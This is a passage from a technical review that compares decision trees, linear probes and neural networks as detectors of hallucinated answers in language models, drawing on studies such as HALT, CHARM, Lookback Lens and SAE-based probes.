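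These results therefore don't show whether the readable part of HADEMIF lowers accuracy, or even whether it contributes much. Setting H to a constant would show how much the tree adds to the system. Replacing D3T with a small neural network that takes the same eight signals and trains on the same examples would give a matched comparison. If the network did no better, the tree's structure would not be lowering accuracy. If it did much better, the eight signals would contain more information about hallucinations than D3T's narrow lead over the single signals suggests.

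## With a handful of signals, do neural networks detect errors better than trees?

There is little evidence that neural networks detect errors better than trees when both get the same few numbers about each answer. Trees usually do about as well as small networks, and where a tree does much better, the network often had too little training or badly scaled inputs. Neural networks are more likely to have an advantage when they can read the signal at every token, because a tree normally gets only a summary of the whole answer. The size of that advantage is still unknown because the main experiment on it used weak baselines.

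### The same four inputs for both classifiers

Zhang and colleagues ran the kind of matched comparison that HADEMIF lacks. To test whether a language model hallucinates more about things its training text rarely mentions, they chose RedPajama-INCITE-7B, whose 1.3 trillion tokens of training text are public. They built an index to count how often any phrase occurs in that text. One example question asks who wrote the Communist Manifesto, published on "Feb 21, 1848". The phrase "21, 1848" occurs 4,649 times and "for the Communist" 56,306 times.

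The trees and the network got four inputs: the mean log-probabilities of the question and the answer, and a measure of how common each one's phrases are. The results below use labels from the exact-match rule. The researchers sampled equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. They trained on 80% of the answers, tested on the other 20%, and repeated this with five random seeds.

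The table gives the mean test accuracy and the standard deviation across seeds when the phrase measures are raw counts. The threshold in the first column uses only the answer's log-probability. TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a version of the NQ search queries, require the model to answer from memory. CoQA's questions are about a passage in the prompt.

| Dataset | Threshold | Tree, depth 3 | Tree, depth 7 | MLP |
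|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 ± 0.018 | 0.781 ± 0.026 | 0.778 ± 0.014 | 0.781 ± 0.018 |
| NQ-Open | 0.642 ± 0.126 | 0.727 ± 0.057 | 0.733 ± 0.066 | 0.588 ± 0.102 |
| CoQA | 0.697 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.010 | 0.705 ± 0.015 | 0.704 ± 0.020 |

The depth-3 tree, which is small enough to read in full, tied with the MLP on TriviaQA and beat it by 0.024 on CoQA. The depth-7 tree had almost no lead over the MLP on CoQA. No deeper tree beat the depth-3 tree by more than 0.001 on either dataset, and at depth 20 the accuracy fell to 0.734 on TriviaQA and 0.649 on CoQA.

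### What happened on NQ-Open

There are good reasons to doubt the tree's large lead of 0.139 on NQ-Open. With the answer's log-probability as the only input, the depth-3 tree scores 0.588 ± 0.076 and the MLP 0.546 ± 0.111, both below the plain threshold's 0.642, even though either classifier could have represented that threshold exactly. The threshold also scored higher on the test answers than on the training answers (0.614), most likely by luck.

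The paper does not state how many answers each dataset contains, but the printed results allow an estimate. All the NQ-Open test accuracies under exact match lie within 0.001 of a multiple of 1/165. Five test sets of 33 answers each would produce this pattern and leave about 130 answers for training. With 33 test answers, an accuracy of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.08, so large differences in accuracy between seeds are unsurprising. On this estimate, the tree classified 120 of 165 test answers correctly and the MLP classified 97 correctly. The five test sets probably overlap, so these are not 165 independent trials. The much smaller spread on TriviaQA and CoQA suggests their test sets had several hundred answers or more.

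The MLP also appears to have been undertrained. It classified only 67.6% of its NQ-Open training answers correctly, compared with 83.6% for the depth-3 tree. A network with 4,400 weights should be able to memorise 130 answers, so the cause is probably the training schedule rather than a lack of capacity. Training in batches of 20 gives seven updates per epoch, or 175 over 25 epochs. The optimiser, Adam, usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, here 0.0001, in each update. Each weight could therefore move by about 0.0175 in total, while typical starting weights in a network of this size are several times larger. Zhang and colleagues report that changing the MLP's architecture had a negligible effect, but adding layers or units would not fix a schedule that ends too early.

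The scale of the inputs may also have hurt the neural networks. The count for the token sequence "Manifesto" is about 1.6 million, nearly 350 times that for "21, 1848". Standardising counts that vary this much (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) leaves most values close together and a few far away, which makes it hard for a network to tell ordinary values apart. A tree avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the values.

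The paper's other version of the phrase measure allows a rough check of this explanation. It replaces each raw count with

log((count of the phrase + ε) / (count of the phrase without its last token + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The logarithm brings the values much closer together. The appendix reports both versions for three datasets in three settings: the 7B model under exact match, the 7B model under ROUGE-L, and a 3B model under ROUGE-L. With raw counts, the depth-3 tree beats the MLP in five of the nine comparisons, loses two and ties two. With the logarithmic version, the MLP wins seven and the tree wins two. Most of the gaps are smaller than the standard deviations, and the two versions also contain somewhat different information, so this isn't proof. But a change in the inputs was enough to reverse the usual winner, which would be odd if trees were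 simply the better classifier.

The results for the 3B model are also evidence against a general advantage for trees on NQ-Open. With raw counts, the depth-3 tree scores 0.551 and the MLP scores 0.584. A plain threshold on log-probability reaches 0.585.

Some of what the trees learned on NQ-Open also has little to do with factual error. Zhang and colleagues show a depth-3 tree that isolates 57 hallucinated answers whose phrase scores fall between −1.73 and −1.39. In their examples from this group, the model answered only "Q:", copying the format of the prompt. All such answers score −1.42, so a tree can separate them with two tests, but searching for "Q:" would be simpler.

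The trees also changed a great deal with the training sample. The researchers retrained the depth-3 tree 200 times on resampled NQ-Open data. All 200 trees gave the same verdict on 6% of the test answers when they used all the features, and on none when they used log-probabilities alone. Agreement among 200 trees is a strict requirement, but a reviewer should not assume that a retrained tree would have the same rules.

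### Why simple trees can keep up

Tree-based methods have long worked well on tables with a modest number of meaningful columns. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn et al., 2022) compared tree ensembles with deep networks on medium-sized tables of about 10,000 examples. The ensembles were more accurate, even after an extensive search for good settings for both families.

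To find out why, they altered the data and measured how the gap changed. Adding uninformative columns hurt MLPs more than tree ensembles. Smoothing out sharp jumps in the outcome hurt the ensembles more, which suggests that part of their advantage comes from fitting those jumps. The narrow band of "Q:" answers is an extreme example. Rotating the data, so that each new column mixes all the old ones, removed the ensembles' lead. A tree tests one column at a time and benefits when each column means something by itself, as consistency and mean log-probability do. The numbers in a hidden state usually don't, so trees may not have this advantage there.

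Three years later, *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025), a survey of neural methods for such data, still described boosted trees as strong baselines. It noted that the gains of deep methods sometimes shrink as researchers test them on more datasets, and that trees are more robust to noise and missing values.

Most of this evidence concerns ensembles of hundreds of trees, so it cannot explain why a single tree of depth 3 matches a network. The better explanation comes from the Rashomon set, the set of nearly equally accurate models, which Rudin's case for simple models also relies on. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives conditions under which that set must contain a simple model. Suppose every complicated model has a simple model within some small distance of it. If the Rashomon set includes everything within that distance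 of one of its members, it must include a simple model.

Noise makes such a set large because monitors can disagree on many noisy answers and still have nearly the same accuracy. Suppose that 10% of answers have signal values at which 52% of answers are wrong. A monitor that flags all of them is right 52% of the time, and one that passes all of them is right 48% of the time. If the two monitors agree on all other answers, their overall accuracies differ by only 0.4 percentage points, even though they give opposite verdicts on a tenth of all answers. A network that learned the exact boundary in this region would therefore gain almost no accuracy over a tree that approximated it roughly.

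*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021) repeats a rule of thumb from that work: if several very different kinds of classifier perform similarly, a simple accurate model is more likely to exist. Developers can apply it before choosing a classifier. The TriviaQA results fit the rule well, since a single threshold, two trees and an MLP all score between 0.762 and 0.781. On NQ-Open, the scores vary too much with the sample for the rule to be useful.

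The classifiers have similar scores, but on TriviaQA they all get more than one in five verdicts wrong. A reviewer would probably gain more from adding a new signal than from changing the classifier.

### Further comparisons with equal inputs

Results from other systems are similar, although several also have the problem of a weak network. In an early example from computer vision, *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) built a monitor for networks that recognise objects in images. They simulated memory faults and corrupted images, then tried to detect the cases that changed the network's output without any visible failure. On street scenes with the detector Yolo, 97.3% of their decision tree's flags were right (precision), and it flagged 99.1% of the real cases (recall).

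A network with no extra hidden layers reached a precision of 86.0%. One extra hidden layer raised it to 88.9%, and three raised it to 91.7%. Geissler and colleagues also reported that the networks took longer to train and were harder to tune. The task suited a tree because memory faults typically push a few activations far outside their normal range, where a threshold catches them easily. A false date in a fluent sentence doesn't produce such extreme activations.

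A more recent comparison, *BEACON* (2026), is more relevant because it concerns hallucinations in language models. It used 7,617 examples and gave every classifier the same features. A five-layer MLP had an AUROC of 0.660, a random forest 0.781, and LightGBM, another implementation of gradient boosting, 0.812 on average over five seeds. However, the MLP was less accurate than a monitor that flagged every example would be. Its accuracy was 59.5%, while the published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 62% of the examples belong to the class the monitor flags. With a more competitive network, this comparison would be the best evidence in favour of trees.

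A likely reason, according to the paper, is that one feature contained overflow values as high as 5 × 10¹¹. If a single example had this value and the others ranged from 0 to 100, standardising the column would leave the ordinary values within about 0.00000002 of each other, and the network could hardly learn from them. Without standardising, the huge value would dominate the network's weighted sums. A tree could still split the column at 40. This robustness is a practical advantage of trees, but a developer could also have clipped the values, and the result does not show which classifier would then have done better.

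*CodeTD* (2026) looks for hallucinations in code using features of the language model's attention weights. Its main classifier is XGBoost, but the researchers also tried an MLP with two hidden layers of 256 units, logistic regression and a support vector classifier. They attributed the method's high performance to the features rather than the choice of classifier. They kept XGBoost because it did well on average across the code models, trained in about 30 seconds per fold and needed no tuning. The choice of classifier also made little difference in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), which uses hidden states. It reports that an MLP and logistic regression differ by about 0.001 on Llama 3.1 8B, though neither is a tree.

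### One average or every token

An answer's mean log-probability and the list of log-probabilities for its tokens come from the same signal, but the list contains far more information. Suppose two answers each have five tokens. In the first, every token has a log-probability of −0.5. In the second, four tokens have −0.05 and one has −2.3. The first answer has mild uncertainty throughout, while the uncertainty in the second is concentrated in one token, perhaps the day in a date. Both have a mean of −0.5, so a tree that gets only the mean has to treat them alike.

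In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) built a neural detector to use this detail. At each token, it takes the log-probabilities of the selected token and the 19 most likely alternatives, plus five calculated quantities, including the entropy of the alternatives and the change in the model's uncertainty since the previous token. That makes 25 numbers per token, or 2,500 for a 100-token answer.

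The classifier is a bidirectional GRU, a recurrent network that reads the sequence in both directions and updates a memory at each step. The software then averages the network's output over the 15% of tokens where it is largest, so that a short burst of uncertainty still counts in a long answer. A final weighted sum gives the probability of hallucination. The network has about 5 million parameters and trains in 10 to 25 minutes on one graphics card.

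Shapiro and colleagues trained it on 60,008 labelled responses from chat, question answering, summarisation and data-to-text tasks. They tested it on 8,114 responses, including some from reasoning and world-knowledge tasks absent from the training data. The labels come from existing datasets. On reasoning tasks, a response counts as hallucinated if any step or the final answer is wrong. Different models wrote the responses, so the software fed each one through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the probability Llama assigned to each token.

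The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hallucinated and correct classes. The F1 of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall. A monitor that always predicts the same class scores 0 on the other class and about 0.33 overall.

| Classifier | Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | summary statistics | 0.418 |
| Logistic regression | summary statistics | 0.430 |
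| Threshold | mean change in uncertainty | 0.480 |
| Weighted random guess | none | 0.507 |
| One-directional GRU | every token | 0.600 |
| Transformer | every token | 0.618 |
| Bidirectional GRU (HALT) | every token | 0.670 |

This table gives a poor estimate of how much the information lost by averaging matters, although Shapiro and colleagues take the gap between summaries and sequences as evidence that the loss is important. XGBoost and logistic regression both score below random guessing and below a threshold on one averaged signal, which either could have reproduced if that signal was among its inputs. F1 scores between 0.33 and 0.5 often mean that a classifier gives nearly everything the same label, which a badly placed cut-off can cause even when the underlying ranking is useful. An AUROC for XGBoost would have distinguished a bad cut-off from a bad ranking, but the comparison reports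 only F1.

The sequence models find a real signal. HALT's AUROC is 0.72, compared with 0.56 for predicting from response length alone. It also slightly outscores two much larger detectors that read the text itself, LettuceDetect (macro-F1 0.640) and a text classifier trained on HALT's training data (0.619). The GRU still scored 0.593 when it received only the selected token's log-probability at each step, without the 19 alternatives. This suggests that much of its performance comes from receiving a separate value for each token.

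However, HALT does not lead on every task. On code generation, HALT scored 0.477, while a single threshold on the average entropy of the alternatives scored 0.667. On answers that Llama generated, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 for SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, but 0.65 for CoQA and 0.59 for XSUM, a set of news summaries. HALT also depends on the language model it was trained with. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540 when it was given log-probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B instead of Llama's.

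A tree can recover part of what averaging loses if the developer gives it better summaries. For the two five-token answers above, the minimum log-probability is −0.5 in one and −2.3 in the other, so a single test separates them. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists many such features, including the minimum, the standard deviation, the log-probability of the last token, the 90th percentile of entropy and the largest jump in entropy. A person can understand each of these, and some point to a particular token. But even a long list loses most of the information about the tokens' order, and with every extra feature a greedy tree is more likely to find a pattern that is due to chance.

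Eliseev and Maksimova (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in LLM Responses Using Token-Level Log-Probability Signals*, tried this approach on about 68,000 answers by Mistral 7B. They used seven summaries of the token log-probabilities, including the minimum, the median and the share of tokens below −5, along with word statistics from the prompt and answer. They labelled an answer as hallucinated if the weighted sum of a judge model's hallucination score (weight 0.6) and the answer's distance in meaning from a reference (weight 0.4) was at least 0.5. A random forest of 300 trees reached an AUROC of 0.88, and the log-probability summaries contributed more to its predictions than the word statistics did.

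That figure is not comparable with HALT's 0.72, because the data and labels differ, and it is probably too high for new prompts. The dataset contains up to four answers to each prompt. Eliseev and Maksimova describe splitting it so that each part has the same share of hallucinations, but they do not mention keeping all the answers to one prompt together, so the forest may have seen a test prompt during training. They also picked answers with the highest and lowest risk scores, which they calculated from the log-probabilities. This makes log-probability look more useful than it would be on ordinary answers. The forest's trees had no depth limit, so the result does not show what a readable tree could do, and the study did not train a neural network for comparison.

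A fair test of HALT's claim would vary the inputs and the classifier separately. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) does this by training logistic regression, a random forest and an MLP on the same four sets of features, which range from 17 statistics to one. Adding HALT's GRU to such an experiment would show how much of its lead remains when the trees get more than averages. Retraining the GRU on answers with their tokens in random order would show how much the order matters. If it did equally well on the shuffled answers, a tree with the right summary statistics might match it. If its accuracy dropped sharply, the GRU would be using patterns that features such as the minimum and the standard deviation cannot capture.

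## Do trees lose accuracy when they read the model's hidden states?

A single readable tree probably loses accuracy on raw hidden states, because signs of an error are usually spread across hundreds of numbers and a short tree can test only a few. The size of that loss is unknown, since the main studies test ensembles of trees or no trees at all. Boosted trees are somewhat less accurate than linear probes on some inputs and about as accurate on others. More complex neural networks have little advantage over linear probes on hidden states, so the main alternative to a tree is often a linear probe.

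### One coordinate at a time

A hidden state has about 4,000 numbers, or coordinates, in a language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A tree tests one coordinate at a time, so it does badly when the useful quantity is a direction, a weighted combination of many coordinates.

As an artificial example of this difficulty, suppose the d coordinates are independent standard normal variables and an answer is wrong exactly when their sum is positive. A linear probe with a weight of 1 on every coordinate and a threshold of 0 makes no mistakes.

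Now take a tree that reads k different coordinates on each path. Even if it had their exact values, its best guess would be the sign of their partial sum, because the unread coordinates are equally likely to add up to a positive or a negative number. Choosing the next coordinate according to earlier results doesn't help, since all the coordinates are alike. The partial sum has variance k, the full sum has variance d, and the correlation between them is √(k/d). Two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so the tree's accuracy is at most

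1/2 + arcsin(√(k/d))/π

| Coordinates read on each path | Highest accuracy, d = 100 | Highest accuracy, d = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55.5% | 50.9% |
| 10 | 60.2% | 51.6% |
| 50 | 75.0% | 53.6% |

A real tree does slightly worse than this limit because each split tests only which side of a threshold a value falls on. With d = 100, three splits at 0 give about 54.8% accuracy. To reach 80%, every path would have to read 66 of the 100 coordinates, and a tree with 66 tests on every path has about 7 × 10¹⁹ leaves.

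Finding good coordinates is also difficult. With d = 4,000, each coordinate has a correlation of only about 0.013 with the label. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.032. The greedy algorithm picks the coordinate that looks best in the sample, which would typically show a correlation of about 0.12, almost entirely by chance. A linear probe learns from the same noisy sample and would not be perfect either, but it can add up small contributions from many coordinates.

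Gradient boosting partly escapes the limit because it sums the outputs of many trees. For example, 250 trees of depth 5 contain up to 7,750 tests, which is enough to use every coordinate and approximate the sum, but too many for anyone to read.

The formula illustrates the problem but does not estimate the loss for a language model, because real coordinates are correlated, so each one carries information about others. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, a linear probe that read 100 randomly chosen coordinates out of about 4,000 reached an AUROC of 0.840, compared with about 0.57 for the same number of coordinates in the artificial example. A short tree on real hidden states should therefore do much better than the table suggests, though the paper does not test one.

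### Rotating the data first

If the data is rotated so that one axis points along the sum, a tree can solve the artificial example with a single test. Rotation hurts trees on ordinary tables, as Grinsztajn and colleagues found, because it mixes meaningful columns. But the coordinates of a hidden state are already mixed, so a suitable rotation can help.

The usual choice is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the coordinates with components, each a weighted sum of all the coordinates. PCA orders the components by how much the data vary along them. Developers usually keep only the first few dozen, which also leaves the tree fewer candidates to choose from.

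PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can miss the direction that separates the classes. In the artificial example, every direction has the same variance, so PCA is no more likely to pick the sum than any other direction. Real hidden states have a milder form of this problem. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, the direction between the average factual and the average hallucinated answer accounts for less than 3% of the total variance. A linear classifier on five directions chosen by variance had an AUROC of 0.795 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Choosing the five directions using the labels raised it to 0.926, and keeping 100 directions chosen by variance raised it to 0.925.

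Rotation also makes the tree's tests unreadable, because each test can use a different sum with thousands of terms. For example, a test on the fourth component might be "0.013 × number 1 − 0.021 × number 2 + … is above 0.7".

A linear classifier applied after PCA is still one weighted sum of the original coordinates, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. *Grounding Probes* (2026) applies PCA and then logistic regression, a linear probe that converts its score into a probability. PCA only restricts which weights training can choose, so with k components there are k + 1 quantities to fit, instead of d + 1 for the d original coordinates. A tree's threshold tests do not combine in this way, so a depth-3 tree after PCA is harder to read than the linear probe it competes with.

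### Boosted trees and linear probes on the same inputs

The broadest matched comparison is in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an answer to a science question is true. For each text, they took the hidden state of the last token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They trained five kinds of classifier on up to 1,024 examples: logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training examples), XGBoost and a small MLP.

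Logistic regression had the highest test AUROC more often than any other method, but a count of wins does not show how far behind XGBoost was. The hyperparameter search may also have favoured logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings per method, which covers logistic regression's single hyperparameter well but gives XGBoost only ten random combinations of its eight. Most of the tasks are also unrelated to hallucination.

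In *Data-efficient Meta-models for Evaluation of Context-based Questions and Answers in LLMs*, Belikova, Polev and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to everyday monitoring, detecting answers that the supplied documents do not support. Human annotators labelled one dataset, RAGTruth, and GPT-4 labelled the other two, ExpertQA and EManual. The researchers trained on only 50 to 1,000 examples (at most 500 for RAGTruth) because labels are expensive in practice.

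They compared logistic regression with CatBoost, another implementation of gradient boosting, and TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for small tables. Each classifier received either PCA-reduced hidden states or lookback ratios, which measure how much the model attends to its prompt compared with its own earlier words. The table gives their AUROCs, averaged over the three datasets.

| Inputs | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN |
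|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.752 | 0.724 | 0.759 |
| Lookback ratios after PCA | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.761 |
| Hidden states after PCA | 0.727 | 0.734 | 0.744 |

CatBoost's AUROC is 0.028 lower than logistic regression's on the unrotated ratios, equal to it after PCA, and slightly higher on the rotated hidden states. We would expect this if rotation helps trees more than linear classifiers, but most of the change comes from EManual, where PCA raised CatBoost's AUROC from 0.590 to 0.674 and logistic regression's from 0.661 to 0.687. On RAGTruth, CatBoost already scored higher without PCA (0.803 versus 0.783), and PCA lowered both scores. PCA also cut the number of inputs from roughly 500 to 30, which can reduce overfitting regardless of how the axes are oriented.

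In the paper's overall ranking, TabPFN averages 0.783, logistic regression 0.773 and CatBoost 0.765. These figures are higher than any in the table, so they probably come from the best inputs for each case. The differences between classifiers are much smaller than the effect of adding labels. On ExpertQA, the average AUROC rose from 0.694 with 50 training examples to 0.765 with 250 and 0.799 with 1,000.

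Belikova and colleagues showed that boosted trees can compete once PCA has compressed the hidden states. They did not train CatBoost on unrotated hidden states, where a tree should have the most trouble, and their results don't show how well one short tree would do.

### A signal along one direction

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* helps to explain why linear probes do so well. Its authors, Lee, Seo and Lim, used three language models and three datasets in which the factual and hallucinated answers already exist. The models read these answers and did not write their own. For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers computed

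δ = (average hidden state of hallucinated answers) − (average hidden state of factual answers)

They called this difference the mean shift. The simplest monitor scores a new hidden state by projecting it onto δ. The table compares this monitor's results with those of more flexible ones, averaged over the nine combinations.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto δ | 0.834 |
| δ and four further directions | 0.891 |
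| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| MLP with 256 hidden units | 0.952 |

A single direction therefore provides about three quarters of the best classifier's improvement over chance. Penalizing large weights adds 0.024, which is more than many changes of classifier add in this literature, and the MLP adds nothing.

When the researchers removed δ from the hidden states, logistic regression fell to 0.499. This result is almost guaranteed for a linear classifier, because removing δ gives the two classes the same average, so any weighted sum of coordinates also has the same average in both. It is therefore weaker evidence that the mean shift is necessary than the researchers suggest. A tree or an MLP could still use a difference in spread or shape. Logistic regression and the MLP tied on the full hidden states, which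 is better evidence that such nonlinear patterns add little.

The researchers also built twelve alternative classifiers, none of which is a decision tree. Some track how the hidden state changes between layers. Eleven of the twelve have comparable scores, all between 0.680 and 0.890. The researchers designed these classifiers to test particular ideas about the signal and do not present them as the strongest available detectors.

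In a further experiment, the researchers ranked the coordinates by their weight in a sparse linear probe and retrained on the top ones. The top 50 gave an AUROC of 0.896, the top 100 gave 0.919 and the top 200 gave 0.933, compared with 0.950 for all of them in the same experiment. A depth-3 tree can test at most seven coordinates. The choice of those seven is also uncertain, since only four of the top 20 coordinates were the same across all five training samples.

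The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from existing answers, whereas a monitor has to judge text the language model wrote itself. In a pilot with 817 examples from Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers took δ from the existing answers and applied it to generated ones. The AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.477, which is about chance. A linear probe trained on generated answers might still work, but it would need a different direction.

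*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also found that linear probes were enough. It compared linear and MLP probes on 12 combinations of model and dataset. Their AUROCs differed by at most 0.01 in all 12 combinations, and by at most 0.005 in ten of them. The best probe also beat the best method based on repeated answers by at least 0.367 in all 12.

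This large lead is over individual output signals. A developer can combine several, so the lead does not necessarily rule out a tree that uses only output signals. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a stronger monitor from all the output-side information available when the answer is produced, then added hidden states to it. The addition raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended answers and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

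If this result holds more widely, a developer who wants readable rules may lose little accuracy on open-ended answers by leaving out hidden states. The tree would still have to be as accurate as the strong output-side monitor, and a short tree that uses four signals might not be.

### Attention as a ratio and as a graph

Attention weights are easier to summarise in words than hidden states. In each attention head, one of many units that compute attention in parallel, every new token distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. *Lookback Lens* (2024) reduces these weights to one number per head. For each new token, the method calculates the average weight on a prompt token, P, and the average weight on an earlier response token, R. The lookback ratio is

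P / (P + R)

A low ratio means the head attends mostly to the model's own words. *LEMON* (2026), a more recent monitor trained on attention maps, describes the reasoning behind the ratio: a token generated mainly by attending to the earlier response is more likely to be a hallucination.

The ratio uses averages per token, so it differs from the share of attention that goes to the prompt. Suppose a prompt of 100 tokens gets 60% of the attention and 10 earlier response tokens get 40%. Then P is 0.006, R is 0.04 and the ratio is 0.13, even though the prompt gets most of the attention. If the response grows to 40 tokens and the shares stay the same, the ratio rises to 0.375. A tree with a fixed threshold on this ratio could change its classification just because the response got longer.

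*Lookback Lens* computes one ratio per attention head, so a language model with 32 layers of 32 heads gives 1,024 ratios for every token. Each ratio has a plain definition, but nobody can say in advance why head 7 of layer 12 should matter more than head 8. The paper combines the ratios with logistic regression, which did slightly better in its own tests than a classifier on hidden states.

*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) describes CHARM, a system that keeps much more of the attention data. It treats every token as a node in a graph and draws an edge wherever one token attends to another with a weight above 0.05. Each edge carries the weights from all heads. At every step, a small MLP computes a message along each edge, CHARM combines the messages arriving at each token, and a second MLP updates the token's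 representation. The final layers convert the representation into a probability of hallucination.

Frasca and colleagues prove that one round of this process can approximate the lookback ratios as closely as desired, provided that CHARM keeps all the edges and the texts have a maximum length. CHARM can therefore, in principle, learn all the information in the ratios.

They tested it on LLaMA-2-7B-chat's answers to document-based questions (NQ) and its summaries of news articles (CNN). The labels mark the tokens that belong to hallucinated passages. They also made sure that no text appeared in both the training and test data, which the original *Lookback Lens* split had not guaranteed.

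| Monitor | NQ | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.498 | 0.544 |
| Linear probe on layer 24 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| Lookback ratios, original settings | 0.708 | 0.719 |
| Lookback ratios, tuned penalty | 0.719 | 0.744 |
| CHARM, attention only | 0.748 | 0.754 |
| CHARM, attention and layer 24 | 0.722 | 0.709 |

CHARM's AUROC is 0.029 higher than that of the tuned ratios on NQ and 0.010 higher on CNN. On CNN, tuning the penalty in logistic regression raised AUROC by 0.025, more than replacing the method with a graph network did. Adding hidden states made CHARM worse on both datasets, perhaps because the larger network fitted chance patterns in those states.

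The gap looks somewhat larger in the area under the precision–recall curve, which emphasizes finding rare hallucinated tokens with few false alarms more heavily. CHARM scores 0.403 against 0.343 on NQ and 0.227 against 0.197 on CNN.

These gaps reflect both CHARM's richer inputs and its more flexible classifier. To measure the value of the graph, Frasca and colleagues removed the edges, which carry the attention between tokens, and trained a network on each token's features separately. On CNN, this network's best AUROC was 0.708, which is 0.046 below the full system. It was also below logistic regression on the tuned ratios, so the neural network had no advantage over a linear classifier that had a summary of the attention.

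Rich data were not enough either. Replacing the learned messages with a fixed average over the edges gave an AUROC of 0.668 on NQ and 0.705 on CNN. The average does not distinguish the prompt from the response, which may explain why it does worse than the lookback ratios.

A good deal of CHARM's lead over the ratios probably comes from its richer inputs, but the experiments don't show exactly how much. Training an MLP on the same 1,024 ratios would separate the effect of the inputs from the effect of the model type. If the MLP only matched logistic regression, CHARM's lead would come from information that the ratios leave out. None of the tested monitors is a tree, so the results don't show how accurate readable rules over these ratios would be.

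Linear probes also score fairly close to CHARM when judging whole responses. On questions about films, the best single-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.770 and CHARM had 0.803. The figures were 0.766 and 0.778 on a test of gender bias in resolving pronouns, and 0.781 and 0.817 on arithmetic.

### How transparent is a linear probe?

Researchers sometimes choose linear probes for their transparency as well as their accuracy. *EnsemHalDet* (2026), a monitor for models that process images and text, trains a separate logistic regression for every attention head and every layer. The paper justifies this choice by citing the method's "simplicity, interpretability, and computational efficiency".

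A probe's calculation is simple. The score is one weighted sum, so each coordinate's contribution can be computed exactly. But as Spanioli and David (2026) point out in *GATEWATCH*, individual coordinates rarely correspond to recognisable concepts. If a probe flags "July 16, 1969", the largest contributions might come from coordinates 412, 3,077 and 1,950, and a reviewer could not use that list to understand why the date was flagged.

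People can still learn what a probe responds to by running it on a lot of text. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with a logistic regression trained to tell ChatGPT's writing from human writing. They ran it on more than 2.5 million tokens of ordinary text and found that most of the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation. In the training data, the machine-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so the probe had learned a shortcut that has little to do with style.

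They also looked at cases in which a probe's high-confidence predictions contradicted the labels. In CoLA, a standard set of sentences labeled as grammatical or not, a probe classified "Rub the cloth on the baby torn" as ungrammatical, although the dataset labels it grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from the dataset's label on 25% of 1,000 sampled sentences.

Both checks are useful, but they also work on nonlinear probes because they need only a score for each text. They describe how the probe behaves in general and don't explain individual flags.

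The weights are also a poor guide to why the language model made an error. In a pilot on Qwen2.5 7B, Lee, Seo and Lim shifted the hidden state along δ while the model answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Accuracy changed by 0.058 between the two ends of the range of shifts, more than for any of ten random directions. Shifting along the weights of the logistic regression, the probe with the better AUROC, had less effect, and accuracy stayed between 0.325 and 0.330, within the range for random directions.

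A developer could try to make either classifier readable by replacing the coordinates with SAE features, many of which have descriptions. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on the same 113 tasks. They selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They then added these probes to the five ordinary methods and chose the best method for each task on validation data. An SAE probe was chosen on 14 tasks, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. SAE probes also did not help when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

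Results varied widely between tasks around this average. A single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.999, so a tree with one test would be readable and almost perfect for that task. On a task about beliefs, the best single feature reached only 0.638.

The descriptions can also mislead. The "living room" feature was described as detecting mentions of living rooms, but it did not respond to the phrase in French. The best feature for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A tree that used this feature would give accurate verdicts, but the reason shown for them would be wrong.

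## Can a short logical rule match a probe that uses thousands of features?

A rule that tests about four SAE features can come close to the accuracy of a full SAE probe, but so far only when the rule can read more of the language model than the probe does. Spanioli and David built such rules with a system called GateWatch. Across 24 tasks, the rules were 1.2 percentage points less accurate than SAE probes that read a single layer, and 7.6 points less accurate when both read only that layer. A decision tree using the same few features scored the same as the rules, so most of the loss probably comes from using so few features rather than from writing the monitor as logic.

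### The same rule as a tree and as a circuit

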